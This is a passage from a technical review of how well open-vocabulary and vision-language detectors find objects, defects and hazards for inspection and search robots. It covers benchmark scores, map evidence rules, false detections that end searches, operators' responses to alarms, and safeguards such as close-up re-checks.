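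Robicheaux and colleagues also found that some published scores depend on giving the model a favourable choice of object names. On an older collection of 13 datasets, Qwen2.5-VL had a published AP of 43.1, but the testers had given it only the names of objects that were in each picture. The score fell to 30.9 when Robicheaux and colleagues supplied every name in the dataset, as is usual for detectors. The same change reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9 to 33.7. The lower scores are the relevant ones for inspection, where nobody knows beforehand which objects will be in the picture.

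### Cracks on wind turbines

Damage is harder to detect than equipment, even after extensive training. Wallace, Corley and Lwowski (2025), in *InspectVLM*, tested whether one vision-language model could replace several specialised ones. Their model is not zero-shot. They took Florence-2, which writes the coordinates of its boxes as text, and trained it further on 292,341 pictures from drone inspections of wind turbines, solar farms and buildings. It learned three tasks at once, and they compared it with conventional models that had each trained on a single task:

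| Task | InspectVLM: precision / recall | Conventional model: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a picture shows damage | 73.6% / 89.5% | 62.1% / 59.3% (ResNet-50) |
| Draw boxes around turbine cracks | 16.5% / 19.8% | 46.1% / 43.7% (Faster R-CNN) |
| Mark parts on roofs and solar farms | 34.1% / 60.7% | 36.6% / 68.9% (Keypoint R-CNN) |

InspectVLM was better at flagging pictures that show damage, slightly worse at marking parts and far worse at drawing boxes around cracks. Its size may partly explain its success at flagging, since it has almost ten times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

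Wallace and colleagues sorted the faulty crack boxes into three groups:

- **Inaccurate boxes** had an IoU below 0.5 with the real crack and covered less than 30% of the picture.
- **Oversized boxes** had an IoU below 0.2 and covered more than 30% of the picture, in some cases nearly all of it.
- **Invented defects** matched no real crack.

The model also missed some clearly marked cracks altogether. An oversized box is of little use to a repair crew, but the image may still deserve attention, whereas a false detection sends someone to inspect an undamaged blade.

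Wallace and colleagues suggest several causes. The model places boxes on a coarse grid of coordinates and, unlike Faster R-CNN, does not process the image at several scales. It may also default to a large box when uncertain. When the training prompts varied little, it often repeated memorised answers regardless of the image. A plant that trains a model on one fixed question should therefore check that the model's answers change with the image.

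The test at least included many images without cracks. The crack dataset has about 50,000 image patches and 20,000 marked cracks, so most patches must have none. Many of the cracks are barely visible, which helps explain why even Faster R-CNN found fewer than half of them.

True zero-shot results on these cracks were much worse. Grounding DINO had an AP of 4.48, Florence-2 without the extra training had 3.11, and a third model, PaliGemma, had zero.

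### Other kinds of damage

Detecting damage is difficult partly because the words for it are only weakly linked to how it looks. In *Adapting OpenAI's CLIP Model for Few-Shot Image Inspection in Manufacturing Quality Control*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew a black line on a metal part to simulate a crack and had CLIP choose among five descriptions. It gave 85% to "A nominal metal component" and 6% to "A defective metal component". Both descriptions mention the part, which fills most of the picture, so the choice between them depended on whether CLIP connected a thin line with the word "defective".

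CLIP did much better when Megahed and colleagues used example pictures instead of words. They collected pictures of good and defective parts, compared each new picture with all of them, and gave it the label of the most similar one. With 50 to 100 examples of each class, this method was highly accurate for single parts and surface textures, but less accurate for scenes with many components. For a robot, this favours close-ups of one part over wide views of a pump room.

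General models have achieved some of their better zero-shot results on damage in sewer inspection. Researchers tested 18 of them on 100 frames from SewerML, a collection of sewer-camera images. Half the frames showed no defect, and the rest showed five kinds of defect, with ten examples of each. The models had to name the defect but not locate it. The best, GPT-4.1 mini, had an average F1 of 50% across the categories, compared with 14% for random guessing. It reached 74% on cracks and breaks, but no model correctly identified a production error, such as a wrinkled pipe lining.

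This is accurate enough to help a person decide which frames to review first, but not to replace the review. A common error was labelling harmless discolouration as surface damage. In an earlier test on 200 frames, in which the models only had to detect whether a defect was present, GPT-4V had an F1 of 65%, compared with 81% for a conventional network trained on more than a million sewer pictures. Newer models were not necessarily better at the naming task. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored between 44% and 48%.

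Ten pictures per defect is too few for precise conclusions. If a model finds 7 of 10 root intrusions, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 35% to 93%. The ranking of models only a few points apart could easily change with another hundred pictures.

In one test on concrete, the open-vocabulary detector OWL-ViT gave smaller position errors than the conventional detectors YOLO and DETR. Azizi Zade and Ebrahimkhanlou (2026), in *Vision-Language Artificial Intelligence for Robotic-Based Monitoring*, mapped defects by combining OWL-ViT's detections with depth measurements and the position and viewing angle of a robot or handheld device. Their software also merged estimates from different views. The average position error was 0.56 metres with OWL-ViT, 0.75 with YOLO and 0.97 with DETR.

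An error of half a metre is small enough to guide a technician to the right stretch of wall. But it measures only how accurately the system placed the defects it found, so a system could do well while missing many others. The OWL-ViT figure also comes from the best prompt the researchers tried, and a new site might not have the labelled defects needed to find the best one.

A detector described as "zero-shot" may already have been trained on other defects. *Zero-Shot Learning in Industrial Scenarios* reports an AP of 42.2 on unseen kinds of factory defect for its own model, which had first trained on 18,811 pictures of other factory defects. The unseen kinds could be similar to the familiar ones, and the paper gives "holes" and "irregular holes" as an example of similar categories. The score therefore shows how well training on some defects helps the model detect others, which is an easier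 task than starting from web captions. The developers also removed blank images from the collection, so the score provides little evidence about false alarms on sound products.

On power lines, the obstacle is partly a lack of pictures. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) explores generated pictures as extra training material because defects are rare and utilities often keep their inspection pictures private.

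*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of drone pictures of power lines, accounts for the rarity of defects when scoring models. A large majority of its cases are normal, and it distinguishes between missed defects, invented defects and refusals to answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, ignores how rare defects are, so a model can score well on it even when most of its alarms are false.

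### Hazards in a simulated workshop

The best zero-shot result on hazards comes from a general model that received no list of objects to find. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings*, Eskandari, Indukuri and colleagues (2026) built a virtual workshop as it might look after an earthquake. A simulated robot toured the room and sent about 40 pictures to GPT-4o, which was instructed to act as a safety inspector and describe any hazards. The researchers had listed 19 hazards by checking the room against US workplace safety rules.

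GPT-4o found 18 of the 19 hazards and made 4 false reports (95% recall, 82% precision). It missed a gas cylinder that was partly hidden behind another object. Two of the false reports described things that were not in the picture, including a container of flammable liquid. The other two described real hazards incorrectly. In one, GPT-4o said an unsecured gas cylinder was "in a safety zone". This counted as a false report, but it could be as harmful as a miss because a reader could conclude that a dangerous object is safe.

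All the errors occurred where objects stood close together, so errors could be more common in a crowded plant. Results also depended heavily on the model. With the same pictures and prompt, Qwen2.5-VL found only 6 of the 19 hazards, and half of its reports were wrong.

This result is promising for noticing things that nobody named, but it comes from one room. With 19 hazards, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's recall runs from about 74% to nearly 100%. Eskandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision-language models tended to describe safe situations as dangerous, but their study had no hazard-free room to test for this. GPT-4o also did not have to draw boxes, because the software placed each warning at the spot where the robot took the picture.

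### Blur, weather and darkness

Most of these tests used reasonably clear pictures, but a robot may have to work in fog, with a dirty lens or while its camera shakes. An early comparison by Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, shows how differently detectors can respond. It used MS-COCO pictures that software had degraded in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. These are the AP scores at the mildest and most severe levels:

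| Problem | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 20.9 → 15.4 | 29.8 → 19.6 | 23.9 → 21.9 |
| Snow | 18.0 → 8.2 | 25.2 → 10.8 | 24.7 → 17.3 |
| Motion blur | 19.4 → 5.5 | 27.9 → 2.8 | 21.8 → 10.6 |
| Random noise | 22.4 → 4.6 | 28.2 → 2.1 | 21.8 → 12.7 |
| Low contrast | 21.1 → 2.3 | 29.7 → 1.6 | 23.7 → 11.0 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 27.3 → 13.0 | 24.9 → 2.6 | 24.3 → 14.3 |

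YOLO-World had the highest score in five of the six mild conditions and the lowest in four of the six severe ones. A plant that chose its detector by testing on clear pictures could therefore pick the one that performs worst in bad conditions. Compression matters for robots that send pictures over a weak radio link, and the operator can often control it. Simulated fog lowered scores less than blur or low contrast did, which suggests that holding the camera still and cleaning the lens may help more than waiting for clear weather.

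The 15 problems do not include darkness. The closest are noise, which cameras produce in dim light, and low contrast, and both were among the most damaging. A lamp on the robot would reduce both but can also cause reflections. In the construction-site test, even the fine-tuned YOLO11 Nano sometimes mistook reflective surfaces for lights.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it lacks a reliable score for Grounding DINO on clean images. Chhipa and colleagues took the 48.4 they list from another paper, and a slight change in brightness is unlikely to have cut it to the 26.1 they measured. Some other difference in the set-up must account for much of that drop, so it is safer to compare the severity levels with each other. Second, the detectors received only the names of objects in each picture, so the results do not show whether fog or blur makes a detector report objects that are absent.

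Newer detectors seem to cope better with unfamiliar pictures in general. COCO-O is a collection of 6,782 pictures of familiar objects in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade items. In tests by Carion and colleagues, SAM 3's box AP was less than a point lower on COCO-O than on ordinary MS-COCO pictures, while the large version of LLMDet lost almost six points. But these averages are a poor guide to performance in bad weather, because a detector could raise its average a great deal by getting better at drawings, which no inspection robot needs. In Chhipa and colleagues' test, YOLO-World scored 37.9 on the weather pictures, close to its 39.3 on ordinary ones, but only 10.1 on tattoos.

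### Views from above and thermal images

These detectors still perform poorly on images taken from high above the ground. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* compares five detectors on a set of aerial images with 20 kinds of object. The best, SAM 3, reached an AP of only 16.8 at an IoU of 0.5, and Grounding DINO and YOLO-World scored about a tenth of that. Results could be considerably better for a drone hovering a few metres from a storage tank, because its view is much closer.

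Examples help less with aerial pictures than with industrial ones. Ten examples of each kind of object raised SAM 3's AP from 24.0 to 35.4 on the aerial datasets in Roboflow100-VL, and from 9.0 to 40.4 on the industrial ones. One likely reason is that many industrial objects are easy to see but have unfamiliar names, which the model can learn from a few examples, while many objects in aerial pictures have familiar names but cover very few pixels.

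Thermal images are less of a problem than they look, at least when the target keeps its usual shape. On a set of thermal pictures of people and dogs, SAM 3 had an AP of 61.2 with names alone, 70.2 with one example of each and 89.7 with the full training set. This is encouraging for a robot that has to detect people at night, but it doesn't show that the detector can find an overheated bearing, which has the same shape as a cool one. For that, comparing the camera's temperature readings with a fixed limit is probably more reliable than a query such as "hot bearing".

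### Which tasks suit these detectors?

The type of target affects the result even when the model and the scoring stay the same. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on 13 datasets of mostly familiar objects, and these five show the range:

| Target | AP, names alone | AP, 10 examples | AP, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 89.6 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Packages | 74.6 | 92.7 | 98.0 |
| People and dogs in thermal images | 61.2 | 82.2 | 89.7 |
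| Potholes | 29.3 | 45.4 | 58.6 |
| Objects at sea and on the shore, seen from a drone | 20.9 | 39.1 | 40.1 |

SAM 3 detects common, compact objects well from the start. Potholes have a common name, but they are surface flaws without a clear edge, and SAM 3 boxes them poorly even after full training. On the drone pictures, training on the full set hardly improves results over training on ten examples, which again suggests that what is visible in the pictures limits performance.

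Specialised objects and surface flaws both have low zero-shot scores, but training helps more with specialised objects. On the industrial datasets, SAM 3 scored far below its pothole score before training and well above it afterwards, at 68.4. Turbine cracks are a more extreme case than potholes, since Faster R-CNN found fewer than half of them even after training on a large labelled collection. A few labelled pictures may therefore be enough to detect a specialised valve that has a low zero-shot score. A low score is more worrying for hairline cracks, where better pictures may help more than further training.

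Performance also depends on whether a model has to label a picture or locate the defect in it. InspectVLM could flag damaged pictures but could not reliably box cracks, and the sewer models only had to name what a frame showed. In the wooden-plank test described earlier, fewer than half of Qwen3-VL's boxes matched a labelled defect. So general models are better suited to choosing pictures for a technician to examine than to measuring a defect or guiding a repair tool.

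These patterns give a rough forecast for a new task. A person on a walkway is a common whole object, and the robot needs only an approximate position, so a zero-shot detector has a good chance of finding one in a clear picture. Detecting a cable tray fitting probably requires labelled examples. Detecting a fine crack requires a close, sharp picture and a detector trained on similar cracks, and the detector may still miss it. A trained general model may be good enough if it only has to decide which blades a technician should look at, but more than a quarter of InspectVLM's flags were wrong. That share would rise at a site where damage is rarer than in the test pictures.

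## How does a detection error become a wrong decision?

A detection error becomes a wrong decision when software or a person acts on it. If the detector misses a gas cylinder, the robot's software may mark the area as clear and not plan a return visit. If the detector mistakes a heap of rubble for a person, a rescuer may climb into a damaged building for nothing and respond more slowly to the next alarm.

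The robot's task partly determines whether a missed object or a false detection does more harm. A robot surveying a whole site carries on after each detection, so a false detection wastes little time, but a missed object can remain missing from the map. A robot looking for one object usually stops at the first thing its detector labels as that object, so a false detection usually ends the search.

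### From picture to map

In *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) traced this process in the field. They sent an ANYmal robot from ETH Zürich into outdoor areas, given only the boundary of each. The robot had to explore, look for named objects, and map which ground showed signs of a hazard, which it had searched well enough to call clear, and which it needed to search again. The detector, YOLOE, is one of the fast open-vocabulary designs and ran onboard the robot.

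YOLOE outlines whatever matches the queries in each picture. The software then uses a depth camera's distance readings inside the outline to place the object in a cell of the map. It ignores detections without a valid distance, which keeps some false detections off the map but could also remove real objects made of glass or clear plastic, because depth cameras often measure these poorly. The software can also put an object in the wrong place. If its estimate of the camera's direction is off by 1°, an object 10 metres away ends up 17.5 centimetres to one side.

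The team ran 11 missions at three sites. Three baseline missions, one at each site, used the same settings, and the other eight varied them:

| Site and queries | Baseline: objects found | Baseline: false reports | Baseline: ground covered | All missions: objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside ("trash can", "bottle", "can") | 8 of 8 | 0 | 99.9% | 38 of 48 |
| Storage tanks ("orange number plate") | 3 of 5 | 0 | 93.4% | 8 of 10 |
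| Collapsed building ("human", "bag", "backpack") | 3 of 4 | 2 | 100% | 6 of 12 |

In the baseline missions, the robot found 14 of the 17 objects. Both false reports came from rubble that YOLOE identified as a human. Kafkasyali and colleagues attribute the poor results at the building to objects that stood out less from their background.

Coverage is the share of reachable ground on which the software has gathered enough evidence, whether or not the detector has found what is there. In another mission at the building, coverage reached 100% although the robot had found only one of the four objects. A rescue team that took "100% covered" to mean nothing else was there would have been wrong about the other three.

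YOLOE's scores were low even for clearly visible, well-lit objects, so the team kept every detection scoring above 0.12 and relied on the map to separate real objects from false alarms. Unlike a random false alarm, a real object should keep reappearing in the same cell as the robot moves. The rubble evidently kept looking like a human to YOLOE, or looked enough like one in a few frames to leave a lasting error in the map.

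### What ten empty looks are worth

For each cell, the software keeps a running total of hits, H, and of non-detections, M. Both start at 1. The hit rate is

q = H / (H + M)

so a cell that the robot has never seen has a hit rate of 50%. A detection adds its confidence score to H for each measured point that falls in the cell. A non-detection adds at most 0.9 to M. It adds less if the robot was moving fast or was so far away that an object of the expected size would have looked small.

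Suppose that the robot looks at a cell ten times from close by and detects nothing. H is still 1, M is 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, and the hit rate has fallen from 50% to 9%. What those ten looks are worth depends on how often the detector would have seen the object if it had been there. Kafkasyali and colleagues measured this for several kinds of object. At the best distance, YOLOE detected a bottle in 52% of frames and a number plate in 25%. The table compares these with an invented object that it detects in 5% of frames, treating the frames as independent:

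| Detected in | Chance of ten non-detections if the object is there | Chance that it is there after ten non-detections | Hit rate in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of frames | 0.065% | 0.065% | 9% |
| 25% of frames | 5.6% | 5.3% | 9% |
| 5% of frames | 60% | 37% | 9% |

The third column assumes that the object had an even chance of being there at the start and that the detector never raises a false alarm. Ten looks without a detection almost rule out the bottle, but they only slightly lower the probability that the third object is there. The map treats all three objects alike because the software has no estimate of how often the detector misses each one. YOLOE gives a confidence score for each object it reports, but it doesn't estimate how often it misses one.

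Kafkasyali and colleagues point out that q estimates the chance that the next look will produce a detection, not the probability that a hazard is present. If a hazard is hard to detect, its cell can have a low q. The planner, or someone reading the map, can then mistake a well-observed cell with a low q for a safe one.

*Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) uses a rule that does take the miss rate into account. After each non-detection, the robot multiplies the odds that the object is there by

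(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 2%, one frame without a detection roughly halves the odds that an object is present if the detector finds such objects in 52% of frames. If it finds them in 5% of frames, the odds fall by only 3%. The rule is only as accurate as the detection and false-alarm rates, which someone has to measure for each kind of object in conditions like those on the site.

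Real frames are correlated, so repeated looks provide less evidence than either rule implies. Suppose that a detector finds a plate in every sunlit frame and in no shaded frame, and that half of all frames are shaded. Its average detection rate is 50%, so if frames were independent, the chance of missing the plate ten times in a row would be about 0.1%. But if the robot takes all ten frames within a few seconds, the plate is either sunlit in all of them or shaded in all of them, and the chance of ten misses is 50%. Something similar happened at the storage tanks, where YOLOE detected the orange plates inconsistently depending on whether they were in sun or shadow.

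The *SAFARI* software limits the problem by counting several non-detections of a cell within one frame as one, and by capping the total evidence for each cell so that similar views cannot build up unlimited confidence. However, the cap scales H and M down together and leaves the hit rate unchanged, so a cell that the robot has viewed a hundred times from the same bad angle can still have a hit rate close to zero.

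The rule adds hazards more readily than it removes them. Suppose that, after the ten empty looks, a single false detection with a score of 0.5 puts 20 measured points in the cell. H rises from 1 to 11 and the hit rate from 9% to 52%. It would then take about a hundred more empty looks to bring the rate back to 9%. This is sensible if a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm, but one bad frame can affect the map for a long time.

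### How the map changes the route

The robot plans its route from the same map. It heads for reachable ground that it has not yet observed well enough, so an error in the evidence changes where it looks next. A missed object can cause the robot to leave the area too early to correct the miss.

The clearest example is the size setting, which tells the software how large the objects are likely to be. Kafkasyali and colleagues ran the roadside mission once with an assumed radius of 20 centimetres and once with 1.2 metres:

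| Assumed radius | Route | Time | Ground covered | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 313 m | 744 s | 99.9% | 8 of 8 |
| 1.2 m | 246 m | 570 s | 99.9% | 4 of 8 |

With the larger setting, the software treated non-detections from further away as good evidence that nothing was there. The robot therefore crossed the area in long lines instead of tight back-and-forth passes, which shortened the route by 21%. It still found both trash cans, which are about a metre tall, but missed some of the small litter, a difference the coverage figure did not show.

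The comparison used only one run per setting, with everything else kept the same, so chance may account for part of the gap. In four other roadside missions with the smaller setting, in which the team changed other things, the robot found six, six, six and eight of the objects. The four it found with the larger setting is the lowest result of all six missions, but the usual loss from that setting could well be less than half the objects.

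The measured detection rates suggest that results were worse for small objects because both settings gave too much weight to non-detections from far away. YOLOE found trash cans in more than 90% of frames at distances of up to 6 metres, but it rarely found bottles or number plates from more than 3.5 metres away. The larger setting still gave full weight to a non-detection from 6 metres. Even the smaller setting gave a weight of about 0.6 to a non-detection from 5 metres, where the detector would probably have missed a bottle anyway.

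Size also didn't fully predict what YOLOE could detect, since the number plates were larger than the bottles but were detected in half as many frames. Choosing the setting for the smallest object that matters is a reasonable precaution, but a site can do better by putting out sample objects and measuring how often the detector finds them at each distance. It would have to repeat this test for new queries. Changing the queries also took about 30 minutes on this robot, because the team had to rebuild the detector for the onboard computer each time. That delay could be a problem for a rescue team with a new description of a missing person's bag.

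### When a false detection ends a search

Robots that look for one named object follow a simpler rule. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) describes a typical version. The robot keeps driving to the most promising unexplored edge of its map until it detects the target, then immediately drives to the target and stops.

A miss under this rule is often recoverable, because the robot keeps exploring and may see the object again from somewhere better. After a false detection, it stops exploring. It reports success, and the operator learns of the error only by checking. In recent tests, false detections were among the commonest causes of failure:

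| System | Tests | Failures caused by a false detection |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | 66 runs with a real Spot | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Before You Move* | 600 simulated runs | 72 of 178 (40%) |
| *MarvisNav* (2026) | 5,195 simulated runs on three benchmarks | 58% to 65%, depending on the benchmark |

Chua and colleagues used two open-vocabulary models, YOLOE to propose objects and then SAM 3 to remove unlikely ones. Their Spot robot searched a university floor for 11 kinds of object and found the target in 30 of the 66 runs. Five of the 15 false detections occurred in searches for a projector, which the robot never found. Another 14 runs timed out, nearly all of them searches for small or medium-sized objects.

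The balance between these two kinds of failure depends partly on the thresholds. Both models started with a threshold of 0.5, but in early tests motion blur and distortion made the robot miss objects as large as wheelie bins. The team lowered the thresholds to 0.3 for YOLOE and 0.35 for SAM 3. This helped the robot find large objects but probably also let through more false detections, though the team did not test this separately.

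A newer detector does not necessarily solve the problem. Feng and colleagues used Mask R-CNN, an older fixed-list detector, for most of their simulated tests. The robot detected a wrong target in 115 of the 600 runs and stopped there in 72 of them, while it detected nothing in only 30 runs. On a larger set of 1,000 runs with ten kinds of target, the success rate was 44.2% with Mask R-CNN and 42.7% with SAM 3. Labels taken directly from the simulator raised it to 67.8%, which gives an idea of how much the detectors' errors lowered the success rate.

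Some of these errors come from the benchmarks. The *MarvisNav* team checked all 1,000 runs in one benchmark and found benchmark faults in 52. In one example, the labels omitted a real chair, so a robot that reached it was counted as having failed. Other problems can also cause more failures than false detections. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports that false detections ended 19.7% of runs on one benchmark and 8.8% on another, where more than twice as many runs failed because the target was on a different floor.

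The rule is even riskier when the operator wants one particular object. In *RoboFind*, Liu, Quan and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that finds belongings for people who are blind or have low vision. It first stopped at the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials, often because a similar object was nearby. The full system compares each candidate with pictures of the owner's object and keeps searching if they do not match. It succeeded in 17 trials, stopped at a wrong object in one and ran out of time or broke down in two.

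The check rejected 27 of 28 wrong candidates and accepted 17 of 20 right ones. It uses a similarity score with a threshold of 0.6, but no threshold would have been perfect, because a wrong chair scored 0.67 and the right suitcase scored 0.51. Successful searches took 226 seconds on average, against 160 seconds when the first stop was right. For an inspection robot looking for valve V-102 among identical valves, an extra minute would usually matter little, but comparing pictures might not distinguish the valves, so the robot would still have to read the tag.

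All these tests assume that the target is somewhere in the building. When it is not, the search can end correctly only if the software concludes that the target is absent. Paul and colleagues found that the software rarely does this without a visual check.

### How people respond to alarms and to silence

Researchers who study automation distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting on an alarm. Reliance, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines it, means accepting the absence of an alarm as a true picture of the world. False alarms mainly threaten compliance, and misses do harm when reliance is too high.

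*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how frequent false alarms make people respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Designers want to miss as few critical events as possible, so they set alarm thresholds very low, and most alarms are false as a result.

A low threshold can therefore reduce the number of leaks a plant deals with. Suppose a detector finds 90% of leaks at a low threshold but raises so many false alarms that technicians check only half of all alarms. The plant then deals with about 45% of its leaks. With a stricter threshold, the detector might find only 75%, but the plant would deal with all of those if technicians checked every alarm. These numbers are invented, and how much people reduce their checking varies widely.

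The evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. It cites simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, and others in which compliance stayed about the same. In one study, drivers who had learned to ignore the system because of false alarms were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

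Operators' knowledge of the system may also matter. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked people to find mines in sonar images with the help of a detector whose false-alarm rate varied. They told only some participants about the change, and the false-alarm rate had a significant effect among those who weren't told. A plant that changes a detector's threshold should probably tell the people who respond to its alarms.

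In extreme cases, an alarm carries no information. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* reports that, in the forest tests described earlier, GLIP at a threshold of 0.25 detected a "person" in every picture without people, so it would be sensible for an operator to ignore that alarm.

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to overlook a system's errors when it is highly reliable, and both experts and beginners do this. In one study, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task themselves. After a robot has produced fifty correct maps in a row, people may therefore not check the next one.

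A false alarm can also distract from a miss in the same picture. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a fault-finding experiment in which the system missed a fault and highlighted an area without one instead. The combination did more harm than the two errors did separately, although the faults in that experiment were hard to see. In the baseline mission at the collapsed building, the map also showed two humans where there was rubble and left out one of the four real objects. A rescuer who hurried to the rubble would have had less time to look for the object the robot had missed.

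None of this work tested people who supervise inspection robots. Drivers have a second or two to react, and sonar operators study one image at a time. A plant technician may read a robot's report an hour after the inspection round, which leaves more time to think but no chance to check the live camera view when the alarm goes off.

### Waiting for several frames

The simplest safeguard is to act only after several frames show the same detection, which works well against intermittent errors. If a false alarm appears at random in 5% of frames and the software requires detections in at least three of five frames, the false alarm has about a 0.1% chance of passing.

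The same rule discards real objects that the detector finds only occasionally. At the detection rates from *SAFARI*, a bottle would pass 54% of the time and a number plate 10% of the time. Collecting evidence over many more frames, as the *SAFARI* map does, keeps more of these objects if the robot stays long enough.

Repeating a detection does not catch an error whose cause persists. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, as the robot's only guide. The robot stopped only after three consecutive stop instructions from the model, yet it still stopped at a wrong object in six of the 12 trials. The three answers came from nearly the same view and probably repeated the same mistake. Frames from different positions are more useful, because a shadow, a reflection or a poor angle is less likely to affect them all. If the object looks like the target from every side,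 more frames only increase the software's confidence in the wrong label.

### Taking a closer look

A robot can also move closer and take a better picture before it reports anything. In *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal*, Turkar, Dighe and Dantu (2025) tried this with a Spot robot in a drainage pipe in New York State. The pipe is 66 metres long, 1.2 metres in diameter and very dark, and it usually holds some standing water.

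Every five metres, the robot took a wide picture and sent it to GPT-5, a general vision-language model, with a short, deliberately open request to point out anything of concern. The model returned boxes marking suspected defects, each with a reason and a confidence score. The robot then calculated where to stand and how to turn a second camera, and took a sharp, well-lit close-up of each boxed area. From the close-ups, the model classified each suspected defect as confirmed, partly confirmed or not confirmed.

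Two experts from the New York Canal Corporation agreed with the model's reasoning for 61.4% of the first proposals, while eight people without that expertise agreed with it for 74.4%. For one of the eight scenes, the experts accepted none of the proposals.

The paper's abstract sets the 61.4% beside a figure of 80% for the final assessments, but the two numbers do not show how much the closer look improved agreement. The 80% appears to be the experts' average rating of the final written descriptions, 2.4 out of 3, converted to a percentage, so it would measure how well the descriptions read rather than whether the boxes deserved attention. Better evidence for the method is that the proposals it failed to confirm were the ones the experts had also doubted. This suggests that the closer look removes false alarms, though the test was small, with two experts and a handful of scenes.

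The closer look cannot recover a defect that the model did not propose in the first place, because the robot takes close-ups only of the proposed boxes. If a hairline crack is invisible in the wide picture, the second camera never turns towards it. The arithmetic is simple:

final recall = recall of the first look × share of real defects that the second look keeps

The second look can greatly improve precision, but it cannot raise recall above that of the first. If the first look finds 70% of the defects and the second keeps 95% of those, the system reports about 67% of the defects. With a perfect second look, it would report 70%.

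The experts believed that the model had missed no significant defect in 94% of the scenes, while the other evaluators believed this of only 60%. Both figures are opinions, and neither comes from an independent inspection of the pipe wall. The model did identify the pipe's best-known weakness, the joint between the old section and a later extension, in all five pictures of it that the team tried.

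A robot can raise recall by making its first look less selective. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes search drones with two thresholds. If a detection passes the higher one, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If it passes only the lower one, the drone scans the spot more closely, then either raises the alert or dismisses it. The drone can therefore check a weak detection without immediately taking up the operator's time. It still raises no alert for an object it does not detect at all, or for one that looks doubtful in both views.

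Marking more boxes in the first look would add little time to the pipe inspection. Each stop produced three or four boxes, and visiting one took about 15 seconds. Over the full 66 metres, the robot would take roughly 45 close-ups in 11 minutes, so doubling the number of boxes would add about 11 minutes to an inspection of under 90 minutes. The robot could also photograph some places up close on every round regardless of the first look, such as joints, where defects are most likely. A low confidence score is a less dependable reason to take a close-up, because in He's simulated scenes Grounding DINO's score stayed high even when other objects hid the target.

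### Keeping the model out of motion control

The last safeguard is to limit what a detection error can do. *Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes Argos, a four-legged robot that patrols a residential estate. The robot follows a fixed route using laser and stereo depth sensors and conventional planning software. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, is used only to examine the pictures for hazards such as blocked fire passages, standing water and exposed wiring. Property staff receive its findings as messages with the picture, time and place, and a person decides what to do.

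If the model mistakes a puddle for a shadow, the robot still walks its planned route and avoids obstacles. The fixed route also prevents the problem with the size setting in *SAFARI*, where an error in the evidence shortened the search. The drawback is that the robot does not automatically move closer to something suspicious.

Motion control can fail even when it is separate from the object detector. In two of the runs by Chua and colleagues, the depth camera did not register a glass wall, and the navigation software planned a path through it. Spot's built-in collision detection did not react either, and an operator had to stop the robot. The object detector played no part in these failures, so keeping it separate from motion control would not have prevented them.

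Yan and colleagues report that the model detected 95% of blocked fire passages and overflowing bins, 90% of blocked lanes, 88% of standing water and 85% of damaged facilities. They also report that it missed fewer than 5% of hazards overall, which is hard to reconcile with detection rates that imply it missed 5% to 15% of each type. They do not report how many hazards they tested, so the difference could come from small samples or from two ways of counting. The system delivered 99% of its alarms, but this figure measures message delivery, not whether the alarms were correct.

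Human reviewers should catch many of the false alarms, since they see the original picture. How many they catch depends on how many alerts arrive and how tired they are, and Yan and colleagues leave the operators' workload to future study. Reviewing alerts doesn't catch misses, because a miss produces no alert. A hazard could also go unreported if the model detects it but answers in the wrong format, since the software passes on only answers that fit its template. The software should also send reviewers the pictures whose answers don't fit.

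Staff might catch misses if the system also sent them some of the pictures it had marked as clear, mixed in with the alerts and without the model's result. A reviewer who knows that the model found nothing may look less carefully.

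## What would a test have to show before such a detector is relied on for safety?

A safety test has to show how often the detector finds its target in the worst conditions the robot will meet, and how often it raises an alarm when the target is absent. It has to use the robot's own camera, query and threshold, and enough separate objects to make a lucky result unlikely. None of the inspection tests described so far meets all of these requirements.

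### What average precision leaves out

AP on a public benchmark is an average over kinds of object, so it can hide a complete failure on one of them. A detector with an AP of 0.90 on nine kinds of object and 0 on gas cylinders averages 0.81, which would be an excellent benchmark score. Overall recall can hide poor results on small objects in the same way. If a detector finds 95% of large objects and 30% of small ones, and four-fifths of the test objects are large, its overall recall is 82%. A robot that photographs small gauges from across a pump room will find closer to 30% of them.

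AP also summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, while the robot uses only one. The tests with absent objects showed that AP barely reflects false alarms in empty scenes.

### Detection as a function of size

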